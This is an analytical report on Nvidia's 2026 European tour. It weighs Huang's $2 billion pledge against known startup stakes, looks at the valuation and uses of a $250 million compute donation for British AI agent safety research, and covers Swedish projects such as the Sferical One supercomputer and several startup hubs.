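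The British deals look less certain. Butcher wrote of "planned UK investments" the day after the London event, and so did EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The word "planned" may come from Nvidia's own announcement, which would make it more reliable than the headlines saying Nvidia had already taken stakes. 张 reported only that Nvidia had announced investments in the German companies. None of these accounts confirms that any startup had received money.

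Nvidia has since announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and from the board with immediate effect. Contracts the company signed before then still bind it. Any deal that was only planned now depends on his successor, who may not share his enthusiasm for European startups.

### Whether the stakes can add up to $2 billion

If the 14 stakes account for the whole $2 billion, they average about $143 million each. If Nvidia bought a tenth of each company, the companies would be worth an average of $1.43 billion, or $20 billion together, and Doctolib, at the April price, would account for only about $4 billion of that. If Nvidia bought a fifth of each, they would still have to be worth $10 billion together.

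For the companies with known finances, the average looks like this:

| Company | What earlier investors paid | What $143 million would be |
|---|---|---|
| Doctolib | Valuation of €3.6 billion, about $4 billion (April 2026) | About 3.4 per cent of the company |
| Riverlane | Valuation above $400 million (August 2024) | Up to 26 per cent of the company |
| Foresight | $41 million in total, by PitchBook's count | 3.5 times everything it had raised |
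| Boltz | $28 million | 5 times everything it had raised |
| Hiverge | $5 million | 29 times everything it had raised |

The percentages assume that Nvidia bought new shares at the old valuations. Both companies may be worth more now, especially Riverlane, whose valuation is two years old. British law requires government clearance before an investor completes the purchase of more than a quarter of a company in certain sensitive fields, including quantum technology. At Riverlane's old valuation, a purchase of this size would come close to that threshold.

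The $143 million figure for Hiverge is hard to believe but not impossible, since investors in 2026 have sometimes given enormous sums to tiny AI companies with well-known founders. Butcher (2026) reported in *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups* that "astronomical amounts" were circulating on the day of the London event, but that Nvidia did not confirm any of them. He advised treating them with great caution.

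The stakes are surely unequal, so the average matters less than whether large stakes in the larger companies could make up for small stakes in the others. If Nvidia gave Riverlane, Foresight, Boltz and Hiverge as much as all their previous investors combined, and Prima Mente $50 million, the British total would be about $250 million. That would leave $1.75 billion for France, Germany and the unidentified company.

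EconoTimes's figure of nearly $1 billion for Germany is a rough ceiling for the four German stakes from October, since it presumably covers other investments too. If half of it went to those four, the French companies and the unidentified one would have to account for $1.25 billion. A tenth of Doctolib would cost about $400 million, leaving $850 million. If the unidentified stake was small, that would be more than $280 million each for Genesis AI, Pigment and Entalpic.

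If the entire German billion went towards the October stakes, the figure for those three would fall to about $117 million each. But Nvidia would then have spent nothing on Neura, Black Forest Labs, its data centre with Deutsche Telekom or anything else in Germany all year.

The stakes could therefore amount to $2 billion, but only if Nvidia made several very large investments, most likely in France, or a single even larger one. Just under half of Doctolib, for example, would cost nearly $2 billion at the April price and still count as a minority stake, although a holding that large would surely have attracted comment. The total seems more likely to include other projects as well, or money that Nvidia will pay later.

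### Butcher's case that the choices serve Nvidia

Butcher was responding to people on social media who had hailed the tour as a great moment for British, French or German technology. He argued that all the investments fitted "very conveniently" into Nvidia's wider strategy, and that the company was not being generous.

His case rests partly on the companies' products. Foresight helps developers finish data centres sooner, and Nvidia can't sell GPUs for a data centre that isn't ready. Riverlane's work gives GPUs a use inside quantum computers, a technology that might otherwise develop without them. Hiverge can make AI training faster. Boltz and Prima Mente train large models on biological data, which requires GPUs.

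He also sees a political motive. Prima Mente and Ineffable Intelligence, a British AI company in which Nvidia already held a stake, are both in the first group of companies backed by the British government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. Butcher thinks the overlap suits the government, which gets outside confirmation that it picked well, and Nvidia, because companies that taxpayers are helping to grow come to depend on its technology. He adds that American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, which makes growth elsewhere more valuable to Nvidia.

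The argument about products is much stronger for Foresight and Riverlane, which have a specific connection to Nvidia's business that most startups lack, than for Boltz and Prima Mente, whose only connection is that they train AI models. Almost every AI developer in Europe does that, so Butcher could have found that almost any of them fitted.

Hiverge could even reduce demand for Nvidia's GPUs. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for training also halves the number of GPUs needed for the same job. Nvidia gains only if cheaper training leads customers to train more or larger models. That has been the pattern in AI so far, and Nvidia presumably expects it to continue.

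Butcher published his comment on 15 October, before Nvidia announced the German stakes, so they are a fairer test of it. Agile Robots fits the comment extremely well. At the Berlin keynote, Huang presented the Agile One SN, a two-legged robot about 1.4 metres tall that Nvidia developed with the company, mainly for research laboratories. The robot is part of a plan to offer robot developers a ready-made system, so that they can start training for particular tasks without first making the mechanics, sensors and software work together. Agile Robots also describes itself as an anchor customer of Europe's first industrial AI cloud, apparently the one that Deutsche Telekom runs on Nvidia's hardware.

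Mirelo fits Butcher's claim in the broad sense that it trains generative models. The fit is weaker for Avelios Medical and Reflex Aerospace. Avelios's hospital software could bring AI into a large and slow-moving industry, as Doctolib could with its 520,000 professionals, and Reflex may one day want GPUs in orbit for its satellites. Neither company is as directly useful to Nvidia as Foresight or Agile Robots. Butcher's claim holds for perhaps half of the 13 startups, and for the others it means little more than that Nvidia invests in companies that use AI.

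Several of the companies, including Riverlane and Agile Robots, were working with Nvidia before it bought shares in them. This supports Butcher's view that Nvidia chose companies that were useful to it. It also makes it less likely that the stakes drew those companies to Nvidia's technology. The stakes may matter more later, if a competitor offers a cheaper chip and a startup part-owned by Nvidia has to decide whether to switch suppliers. Nvidia's influence would then depend on the size of each stake and whether it comes with a board seat.

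A choice that serves Nvidia can also serve a startup. Riverlane wants faster recalibration regardless of who profits from the GPUs, and Prima Mente needs a lot of computing power in any case. Butcher disputes the idea that Nvidia was doing Europe a favour, but he doesn't argue that the startups made a bad deal.

The coverage of the tour includes no response from the founders to Butcher. The closest thing to an opposing view is more than a year older. In September 2025, the London venture capital firm Hoxton Ventures (2025) joined Nvidia's £2 billion programme for British startups and said the programme would give founders better access to capital and compute. Hoxton had an interest in the programme because it was to invest alongside Nvidia. Its statement also does not contradict Butcher, who never denied that founders would get money and computing power from the arrangement.

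## Computing time for British AI safety research

Nvidia's other British promise that week, made in a press release, was "a compute donation valued at $250 million over five years" for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Targeted News Service, which redistributes press releases, gives the release's dateline as 13 October in Santa Clara, California. California is eight hours behind London, which probably explains why the news reached British readers on the morning of the 14th.

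An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files or running commands, with little supervision. Its mistakes can therefore delete files as well as produce bad answers. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) mentions, as background to the pledge, that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of misbehaving agents. It adds that Britain has no major AI developer but wants a leading role in evaluating AI, partly through its AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models. The claim that Britain has no major developer is true only if one excludes Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

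### Who would get the computing time

Most of it would go to the wider British research community, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI on Nvidia's statement. A smaller part would go to three named recipients:

- BOLD, the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, works on AI systems that learn, adapt and work alongside people. The University of Oxford leads it.
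- SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, explores new open-source designs for AI models and ways to make AI development more accessible. University College London (UCL) leads it.
- Imperial College London would work on safety engineering and robotics.

Going by these descriptions, only Imperial's part is clearly safety research. The other two labs mainly study how to build AI systems, though some of that work may well have safety uses. Nvidia said the computing time would be dedicated to the safety and security of agents, so BOLD and SOFAIR would presumably need suitable projects to use it. EconoTimes lists the security of open models among the planned subjects. Open models are a particular problem because developers can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain them to remove their safeguards.

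Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not said how it would divide the time among the labs. If "most" means more than half, the three named recipients would share less than $25 million a year. None of the coverage explains how other researchers could apply or who would choose between them. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), published in Imperial's student newspaper, reported on 22 October that the college had given no details of the projects or departments that would benefit. Carrillo also writes that Imperial, Oxford and UCL founded BOLD together, so Imperial may benefit twice.

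### Who would supply it

Nvidia says the capacity will be located in Britain and will come from its "Cloud Partners" there, companies that rent out computing on Nvidia hardware. It has not named the companies. Dina reported that Nvidia had yet to agree on the providers, the technical architecture and the commercial terms. The generation of GPU is therefore uncertain too, which greatly affects what a researcher can do in an hour of computing time.

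Nscale, CoreWeave and Microsoft are obvious candidates to supply the computing time, since NVIDIA (2025) listed them as partners when it announced its plans for British data centres. Only Nscale is British, although the others also operate in Britain. Nvidia has not linked any of the three to the research pledge.

### How a compute pledge differs from a grant or a stake

A compute pledge is a promise of computing time, which the giver values in dollars but does not pay in cash. A laboratory with a $1 million cash grant could hire researchers or rent computers from any supplier, including one that uses chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. With a $1 million compute pledge, it could only run programs on the machines provided and would need other funding to pay researchers.

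Nvidia planned to invest in the five British startups in return for equity stakes, which would make it a part owner of each company. It would get no shares that could rise in value in return for the computing time it gave the universities.

Computing time is also harder to save than money. The hours when a GPU stands idle can't be recovered, and the unsigned terms would have to specify whether researchers can use their allowance later. Computing time is still a valuable gift to a university. In *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, published in the London business newspaper City AM, Koopman (2026) points out that public money for this much computing would be difficult to find.

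The remaining difference is that the dollar value of computing time depends on the price someone assigns to each hour, while a cash grant of $50 million is worth $50 million. Dina makes this point by describing the donation as "valued at $250M rather than priced at it".

### What $50 million a year would buy

Computing time is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Dividing the annual budget by the price of a GPU-hour gives the number of GPU-hours it can buy, and dividing that by 8,760, the hours in a year, gives the number of GPUs that could run all year.

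Large customers usually negotiate a price for electrical capacity, not for single GPUs. In October 2026, the newsletter article *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collected such prices from company disclosures, including up to $18.7 million per megawatt per year in Nvidia's own five-year contract with the neocloud IREN. If each GPU draws 2 kilowatts including its share of the surrounding equipment, which is roughly right for the Blackwell generation, a megawatt runs 500 GPUs. Each GPU then costs up to $37,400 a year, or about $4.27 an hour. At this rate, $50 million buys 11.7 million GPU-hours, enough to keep about 1,340 GPUs running all year.

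The other prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected give very different answers:

| Contract used to value the gift | Price per megawatt per year | Price per GPU-hour (estimated) | GPU-hours for $50 million | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | $40 million | $9.13 | 5.5 million | 625 |
| IREN to Nvidia, five years | $18.7 million | $4.27 | 11.7 million | 1,340 |
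| Nscale's average, about five years | $13.45 million | $3.07 | 16.3 million | 1,860 |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $2.21 | 22.6 million | 2,580 |

The same money buys about four times as much computing at the lowest rate as at the highest. CoreWeave's price is high because the customer commits for only a few months. Nvidia's pledge lasts five years, so the long contracts are a fairer comparison. At those rates, $50 million a year would buy between about 1,300 and 2,600 GPUs. But Nvidia could supply 625 GPUs and still describe the gift as $50 million a year by valuing them at the short-term price. Huang used the same price in his Berlin keynote a week later, when he estimated that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure earns $40 billion a year.

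The gift could also be valued at the cost of building the machines. NVIDIA's 2025 plan for Britain was for up to £11 billion of data centres with up to 120,000 GPUs. Technology Magazine's *AI Investment* put the sum at $15 billion, which comes to $125,000 per GPU, including the building. At that rate, 625 GPUs would cost about $78 million to install. Electricity and staff would add to this over five years, but the total could still be far below $250 million. Installing 2,000 GPUs would cost the full $250 million before electricity and staff.

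All these numbers would change with the hardware. Newer GPUs draw more power, so fewer would fit into a megawatt, but each would do more computing per hour. Rental prices usually fall as a chip ages, so if Nvidia fixes the annual amount in dollars, it would buy researchers more hours on the same machines in later years. If Nvidia instead fixes the number of GPUs now, researchers could still be using the same ones in 2031.

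The pledged 1,340 GPUs would be a lot for research on agents. An experiment that uses eight GPUs for a week takes 1,344 GPU-hours, so the annual allowance would cover about 8,700 of them. This suits much safety research, which consists of repeatedly testing existing models under slightly different conditions. The allowance would be less adequate for training large models; Mistral used 4,000 GPUs for Large 4, about three times as many. The British supercomputer Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has more than 5,000 of Nvidia's older Grace Hopper chips, so the pledge would add substantially to what British researchers already have.

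Nvidia committed more money in the United States. Five days before the British announcement, it pledged $1 billion over five years to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers, Dina reported. AMD pledged up to £2 billion to Britain in June, also over five years. That sum is a maximum and includes stakes in startups, so it is not directly comparable with Nvidia's British pledge.

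### Whether the pledge is part of the $2 billion

On the day of the announcement, Dina wrote that Nvidia had not said whether the $250 million counted towards the $2 billion Huang had promised for Europe the day before. This remains unclear from later coverage.

Nvidia made the pledge within the promised week and in one of the tour's cities, which suggests that it counts towards the European total. If that total covers universities and research institutions, as 张 reported, the pledge is also the tour's clearest example of support for them.

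The wording suggests that the computing time is separate from the $2 billion. Huang spoke of investments in Paris, while Nvidia's release calls the computing time a donation. The American commitment also suggests this, because it had the same five-year term and went partly to universities. Nvidia may have planned the two together as support for research, separately from its purchases of European shares. News reports do little to clarify the distinction, since both webindia123 and Koopman call the gift an investment, although Nvidia would own nothing as a result.

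The amount that Nvidia would count is also uncertain, since the first year alone would be only 2.5 per cent of the $2 billion. On 21 October Huang said that Nvidia had already invested nearly $10 billion in Europe. Computing time that nobody had contracted a week earlier, and that researchers would use until about 2031, does not fit well with money already invested. The pledge seems somewhat more likely to have been separate, but the evidence is thin.

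### The warning about dependence on American technology

Koopman reported on 15 October that, according to "analysts", the gift could deepen Britain's dependence on American technology unless ministers make sure that researchers keep control of safety standards. The only analyst Koopman quoted making this point was Indranil Bandyopadhyay of the market research company Forrester, who also thought that the pledge strengthened Britain's position in AI safety.

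He was concerned about the research itself, telling City AM that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks, and a stack is a set of hardware and software designed to work together. According to Dina, the British projects will use Nvidia's OpenShell runtime and its Sentry reference design. A runtime is the software in which a program operates, and it can limit which files or websites an agent may reach. A reference design is a design for others to copy.

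A laboratory might, for example, score agents by how often they try to break the limits set in OpenShell. This test would miss any dangerous behaviour that OpenShell does not record. A company whose agents run in different software might have to adopt Nvidia's product to take the test. If regulators or customers then began to ask for a good score, Nvidia's design would become part of the definition of a safe agent without any official decision.

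This objection applies more strongly to the software than to the GPUs. A model behaves in nearly the same way on another manufacturer's chips, so a test of its behaviour doesn't necessarily favour Nvidia because the laboratory ran it on Nvidia hardware. Researchers could also use the donated GPUs with other software, unless the terms prevent it.

British researchers also depended on Nvidia before the gift. NVIDIA's *The AI Makers* describes British research projects that already build on its technology, including UK-LLM, in which UCL takes part, and Imperial's Nightingale AI. According to UKTN's *What is in the UK-NVIDIA deal?* (2025), Mark Boost of the British cloud company Civo welcomed an earlier agreement between Nvidia and the government but raised the question of long-term resilience. For a group that already uses Nvidia's machines, getting more of them changes little at first, but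 it makes switching less attractive because a competitor would have to beat a free service.

As a remedy, Bandyopadhyay wanted the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to insist on open publication. He also wanted them to tie the work to the national programme for evaluating AI, so that Britain would decide "what 'safe agents' means". Publication would let other researchers find a bias towards Nvidia's tools, but somebody would still have to repeat the tests with different ones. The link to the national programme may matter more, because the institute is also due to test new models from developers such as OpenAI before their release and could check whether the benchmarks work outside Nvidia's software. The terms are still open, so the government could ask for both conditions, although none of the reports describes it as a party to the agreement.

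The other analyst Koopman quotes, Chris Beauchamp of the trading company IG, called the British announcements a "co-ordinated bet" on the country and said they helped Nvidia to "build goodwill with governments", but he gave no warning.

### What Nvidia, ministers and the universities said

None of them is reported to have answered Bandyopadhyay directly. The government commented when the donation was announced, a day before he did. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the donation a vote of confidence in British research and said it would help build "a distinctly British AI future". Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said it would help British researchers to lead. Neither minister addressed who would control the benchmarks, and Narayan, in speaking of a British future, took for granted what Bandyopadhyay thought the government still had to secure.

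Huang's case for the gift was that "AI capability and safety must advance together". Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*, reported that Huang also warned Britain, while in London, against depending on the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic for its most important tasks, and said it should use open ones instead. Open models would let British researchers inspect and adapt what they test, but would not address the concern about Nvidia's own tools.

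In an interview with Bloomberg the same day, Huang said he would stop supplying chips to a customer that was developing unsafe AI, but only after a conversation. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the case hypothetical and saying that "we don't run other people's companies". He was talking about commercial developers, not universities. But a supplier that can cut off customers it considers unsafe has an interest in how researchers define safety, which is a reason to settle the publication terms before the computing time begins.

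## The Stockholm AI hub and Sweden's shared supercomputer

Three Swedish projects involving Nvidia made the news on 15 October 2026, the day after Huang's appearances in London: a startup hub in Stockholm, the supercomputer Sferical One and a support programme for small companies. A fourth, a startup hub called AI Gothenburg, had already opened. Of the four, only the supercomputer has a published cost, and its Swedish owners paid for it.

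| Project | Who owns or runs it | Who pays | What Nvidia provides | Stage in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm hub | Nvidia and a foundation, very probably Norrsken | Unconfirmed | Staff; anything else is unconfirmed | Planned |
| Sferical One | AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, SEB and Wallenberg Investments | The owners | Hardware and software, which it sells | Running |
| Sweden AI Factory's accelerator | Sweden AI Factory, jointly with Nvidia | Public money funds the factory; the programme's own budget is unknown | Expertise, training and help in reaching customers | Announced without a start date |
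| AI Gothenburg | Private entrepreneurs, with public partners | Amounts unknown | Support as a technology partner | Open |

### The hub in Stockholm

The Stockholm hub will put selected Swedish startups and Nvidia employees in one building, alongside a laboratory for demonstrating biotechnology, according to Euronews' *Nvidia to open Stockholm AI hub for start-ups* (2026). The startups will work on health and climate problems.

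Nvidia's partner is the foundation of a co-founder of Klarna, the Swedish payments company. This is very probably Norrsken, which Klarna co-founder Niklas Adalberth set up in 2016. Norrsken supports companies that try to solve social and environmental problems, and it already runs shared offices for startups in Stockholm. Its website also makes a general appeal to "problem engineers" to apply AI to things that matter. The identification is based on how well the project suits Norrsken, not on a statement by the foundation or Nvidia.

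Euronews gave its article two headlines, which suggest different answers about who pays for the hub. In one, Nvidia opens the hub, which suggests a company office that hosts some startups. In the other, Nvidia "joins" the Norrsken foundation to launch it, which sounds more like a charitable project with a corporate partner. Norrsken could easily provide the building and choose the startups while Nvidia provides engineers and laboratory equipment, but that division is a guess. The opening date, the names of the startups and the split of the costs remain unconfirmed.

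Nvidia's staff could help a young company a good deal. A small team's code for its first experiments often leaves a GPU idle for much of the time, for example while it waits for data. An experienced engineer can find such delays and show the team how to split a model across several GPUs or store its weights in fewer bytes. These changes reduce the GPU-hours the startup needs, but they also tend to tie its code more closely to Nvidia's hardware, because the last gains in speed usually come from features that other chips lack.

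A demonstration laboratory normally shows visitors a method in use, so it's unlikely to be a large research centre. In biotechnology, the method might be a loop in which a model proposes a protein, a robot makes and tests it, and the model uses the result to propose a better one. Nvidia already sells software for biological models, and the laboratory would let drug companies see that software running.

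The hub probably accounts for very little of the $2 billion that Huang had promised two days earlier. If Nvidia sent 20 employees at a cost of $300,000 each per year, they would cost $30 million over five years, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Even if the building and the laboratory doubled that cost, it would be only 3 per cent. The hub could account for more if Nvidia also bought shares in the startups there, but a startup's place in the building does not give Nvidia a stake in it, and Euronews's summary mentions no stakes.

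The hub also seems to have been a minor part of Huang's visit. Six days beforehand, Dagens PS listed only the supercomputer's press event and his evening speech.

Nvidia had promised Sweden another centre more than a year earlier. *Swedish Business Consortium to build AI Factory with NVIDIA* (2025), a press release that Reuters redistributed, announced an Nvidia "AI Technology Center" for joint research and training. That centre was part of the supercomputer plan and involved the companies behind it, whereas the Stockholm hub is for startups and is partnered with a foundation. Nvidia may eventually run the two together, but neither announcement is evidence that the other project has opened.

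### Sferical One from plan to operation

The companies and Nvidia presented their plan for the supercomputer on 24 May 2025, when Huang was in Sweden to receive an honorary doctorate from Linköping University. AstraZeneca (medicines), Ericsson (telephone networks), Saab (military aircraft and other defence equipment) and the bank SEB were to build it with Wallenberg Investments. The Wallenberg group holds shares in all four. A jointly owned company would run the machine and give the companies secure access.

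They founded that company, Sferical AI, later the same year. Defence Industry Europe's *Swedish industry companies launch Sferical AI to drive competitiveness in artificial intelligence* describes it as the operator of a "sovereign AI supercomputer". Jenny Nordlöw, a former adviser to the Wallenberg family office, became the company's chief executive. The bearing manufacturer SKF joined the project as a strategic partner but not an owner, and it is unclear whether it contributed any money.

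Sferical One began operating in late summer 2026, about 15 months after the companies presented the plan, so the October event celebrated a machine already in use. Before Huang came on stage, Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, warned against overregulating AI.

The machine is in Linköping and consists of two DGX SuperPODs, according to Datacenter Forum. A SuperPOD is Nvidia's standard design for a complete supercomputer, so customers don't have to work out how to connect thousands of components. Sferical One has 16 cabinets of 72 GPUs each, so each SuperPOD has eight cabinets and 576 GPUs. The GPUs within a cabinet exchange data over very fast direct links. Traffic between cabinets is slower, so a job that fits in one cabinet usually runs more efficiently than one spread over several.

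Even a single cabinet is large enough for most uses. Its GPUs have roughly 20 terabytes of memory in total, and a trained model the size of Mistral's Large 4 would take up about a twentieth of that at one byte per weight. Training a model needs several times as much memory as running it, because the computer also has to store intermediate results and the planned adjustment to each weight.

Even the whole machine is small for training a leading model from scratch. Mistral used about three and a half times as many GPUs for Large 4, so the same training run on Sferical One would take about three and a half times as long, and nobody else could use the machine in that time. The owners are more likely to fine-tune existing models, which means training a finished model a little further on a company's own documents or measurements. This takes a small fraction of the computing needed for the original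 training. The plan to use Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models fits this purpose.

The owners have different hopes for the supercomputer. Dagens PS reported at the launch that AstraZeneca wants to develop new medicines better matched to individual patients, and that SEB expects to improve its customer relations. Saab spoke of predicting how certain scenarios would unfold. Ericsson's aims are less specific, but DIGITIMES mentions better telephone networks among the benefits the speakers expected. These were all still expectations in October, when the machine had been running for only a month or two, which is hardly long enough to produce a new medicine.

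Nordlöw stressed that the data would stay in Sweden, so the companies could use the machine for very sensitive information. That matters to a defence manufacturer, a drug company with patients' records, or a bank with customers' accounts.

According to DIGITIMES, researchers from across the Nordic countries will be able to customise models there. It isn't clear whether this includes university researchers or only people employed by the owners and their partners. Sferical One is privately owned, so it can be a national resource only if its owners let others use it.

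### Why Sferical One is a purchase from Nvidia

Sferical One would count as an Nvidia investment only if Nvidia owned part of the machine or its operator, or had paid some of the cost. Nvidia is not one of the five owners, and its role was to provide the technology. According to the May 2025 press release, the four industrial companies and Wallenberg Investments were to build the system.

DIGITIMES supports this reading. Its article seems to be Nvidia's own publicity, since the photographs are credited to the company and there is no critical comment. Yet DIGITIMES describes the Swedish consortium as "behind the initiative" and says only that the computer is "built on NVIDIA systems". If Nvidia had helped to finance the machine, it would probably have said so in its publicity.

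The project cost more than a billion kronor, or roughly $100 million. That is about $87,000 for each of the 1,152 GPUs, nearly three times the $30,000 assumed earlier for a GPU alone. At $30,000 each, the GPUs would account for about $35 million. The rest would cover ordinary processors, memory, networking, storage, cooling and perhaps some work on the building. Nvidia makes several of these components too, so its sales from the project were probably between $35 million and $100 million.

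The amount Nvidia received is not public. The owners may have bought through a server manufacturer or reseller, which would have kept a share. Nvidia may also have offered a discount to win a prominent customer, which would have reduced its income from the sale without making the sale an investment.

At the price in Nvidia's five-year rental contract, the British compute pledge would keep slightly more GPUs running than Sferical One has. British researchers would use their GPUs for free, while the Swedish companies paid for theirs, so a list of Nvidia's European investments that included both would combine a promised gift with a completed sale.

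Buying probably made commercial sense for the owners if they keep the machine busy. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, Sferical One draws about 2.3 megawatts. At the rates in the five-year contracts used to value the British pledge, renting that capacity would cost between $22 million and $43 million a year. The purchase price equals about two and a third years of rent at the higher rate and four and a half at the lower one. The owners also have to pay for electricity and staff, so they would take longer than that to break even. If the GPUs stood idle half the time, each hour of useful work would cost twice as much.

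Sharing helps with this. An equal split would give each of the four industrial owners four cabinets, though their actual shares are unknown. A drug company that needs 12 cabinets for a week and none for the following month would waste most of a machine of its own. On a shared one, it can borrow capacity from the others and give it back later. Sharing works less well when everybody wants the machine at once, and Sferical AI then has to decide whose job runs first.

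The timing is another reason not to count the supercomputer in the $2 billion. Its owners had planned it 17 months before Huang spoke in Paris, and it was running before the tour began. They may have paid for much of it within the year that Huang's $8 billion covered, but those payments went from Sweden to Nvidia or its resellers.

### The accelerator with Sweden AI Factory

Sferical One is easy to confuse with Sweden AI Factory because the 2025 press release called the companies' planned machine an "AI Factory", in Nvidia's sense of the term. Sweden AI Factory is one of the European Union's 19 publicly funded centres and is also partly based in Linköping. Until 24 August 2026, only weeks before the tour, it was called Mimer AI Factory, as NAISS's *Mimer AI Factory becomes Sweden AI Factory* (2026) explains.

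NAISS, the national organisation for academic supercomputing, hosts the factory at Linköping University in partnership with the research institute RISE. Companies, researchers and public bodies can use its supercomputing resources for free and get help from its experts. For example, a small firm that wants to train a Swedish language model could apply for computing time there. Sferical One's owners bought that system for their own use, so the firm couldn't expect the same access to it.

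On 15 October the factory announced an accelerator programme with Nvidia. An accelerator helps young companies develop their products and find customers, usually over a fixed period. Private accelerators often take a small equity stake in return, but neither partner has mentioned one. The programme is for startups and small and medium-sized companies that have run early AI experiments and want to use AI in their business. It covers medicine and biology, materials science, autonomous systems and computer games, among other fields.

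Nvidia will contribute knowledge of GPU computing, AI software and developer tools, as well as training and help reaching the market, according to *Nvidia ska hjälpa svenska småföretag att utveckla AI* (2026), an article on the electronics industry news site Evertiq. Thor Wikfeldt, the factory's deputy director at RISE, said this expertise complemented the infrastructure the factory had already built. The partners hope to add joint courses and industry-specific workshops later. Evertiq notes that RISE had not said how many companies would take part, when the programme would begin or whether Nvidia would contribute anything besides expertise.

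Public money pays for the computers. Evertiq names only EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers, as the source. RISE's *Sweden AI Factory and NVIDIA Collaborate* also lists Sweden. The contract for the factory's new supercomputer, which EuroHPC signed in April, has a budget of €29.76 million for buying, delivering, installing and maintaining the machine, split equally between EuroHPC and the Swedish Research Council (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Installation was due to begin in 2026.

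That is about a third of what Sferical One cost, though the comparison is approximate because the public budget includes maintenance and the private figure may not. Still, the four industrial companies and their investment partner have bought considerably more computing than this contract will provide for startups, universities and public agencies across Sweden. The factory's users can also apply to other European centres, which narrows the gap somewhat.

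Nvidia's contribution to the accelerator is therefore mainly its staff's time, which could cost almost nothing for a few lectures or a few million dollars for a team of engineers. If the factory bought the new computer's chips from Nvidia, that sale should be counted separately from Nvidia's contribution to the accelerator.

### AI Gothenburg

AI Gothenburg is on the other side of the country and began without the foundation or the Wallenberg companies. Private entrepreneurs started it with the regional development agency Business Region Göteborg and the export agency Business Sweden. Cision's *Sweden accelerates AI for entrepreneurs with NVIDIA as partner*, the press release that announced the project, calls it a public-private hub and names Nvidia as technology partner. The release gives no budget or breakdown of costs between the private and public sides.

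Erik Slottner, the minister responsible for AI, presented the hub in March 2026 at an earlier GTC in California. It has since opened in central Gothenburg, with about 1,200 square metres of space for up to 150 people. More than 100 companies applied and the hub had admitted around 20, with at least 30 expected by the autumn, according to Invest in Gothenburg's *Companies flock to new AI Gothenburg*.

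The companies are at an early stage, and many sell to industry. Staer develops software that helps fleets of robots interpret their surroundings. Konfliktkollen uses AI to find contradictions and gaps in construction documents before building starts, when they are much cheaper to correct. Cognivity AI's battery-monitoring software runs directly in vehicles and other devices, so it doesn't depend on a distant data centre.

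AI Gothenburg takes no equity in the startups it admits, and it chooses them itself. Nvidia therefore gets no stake in a startup when it is admitted and, as far as the hub's rules go, has no say in which ones get in. It could still invest in one separately. Nvidia is one of several technology partners, alongside the Swedish companies Aixia and Qamcom.

The hub negotiates better terms for its members on computing power, AI tools and other services. A startup that gets a discount still pays, and the discount could come from any of the partners. A discount from Nvidia would cost it the income it gave up, which may be nothing if the startup would otherwise have rented fewer GPUs or none.

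## Huang's call for Europe to join the AI race

Europeans will have to pay for most of the AI infrastructure in Europe themselves, as the owners of Sferical One did, and Huang spent much of the tour urging them to do so. His case, pieced together from his appearances in the four capitals, runs like this:

- Europe is behind in AI.
- Staying behind will cost it jobs and industry.
- It can catch up with open-weight models and by putting AI into its factories, above all in robots.
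- The main obstacles are too little compute and too much regulation.

### What Europe would be racing for

"Get in the race" could mean competing to build the most capable models, to have the most compute, or to make the most use of AI in ordinary companies, and Europe's position is very different in each.

Nolan (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*, a Fortune article based on an interview with Huang in London, that Europe still trails in frontier AI models. European developers also have much less money than their American rivals. According to Dina, Nvidia was reportedly considering investing up to $10 billion in the initial public offering of the American developer Anthropic, about three times what Mistral raised from all its investors in its record round.

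The other measures are mixed. The compute shares below are from ABC News. Eurostat (the EU's statistics office) and the US Census Bureau survey companies about their use of AI. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts factory robots.

| Measure | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity | About 5 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Companies using AI, 2025 | 20 per cent in the EU | About 18 per cent |
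| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2023 | 219 in the EU, 429 in Germany | 295 |

The two company surveys aren't quite comparable. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less, so the American figure would be higher if the Census Bureau did the same. Both surveys are also about a year old. Still, the difference is much smaller than the 15-to-1 gap in compute, and some European countries are far above the average, such as Denmark at 42 per cent.

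According to Rißka's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026*, the general view across more than 150 sessions at Nvidia's own conference was that Europe is doing very well but should be a little more "crazy and open". Huang said in Berlin that Europe's AI economy was "starting, and it's accelerating", eight days after telling a Paris audience that Europe needed to get in the race.

### The estimate of Europe's compute

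ABC News published the figures of 5 per cent for Europe and 75 per cent for the United States on 21 October 2026 without giving a source or date for them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published with the research group Epoch AI in April 2025, also put the American share at about 75 per cent as of March that year, and China's at about 15 per cent. That leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else, so 5 per cent for Europe is plausible.

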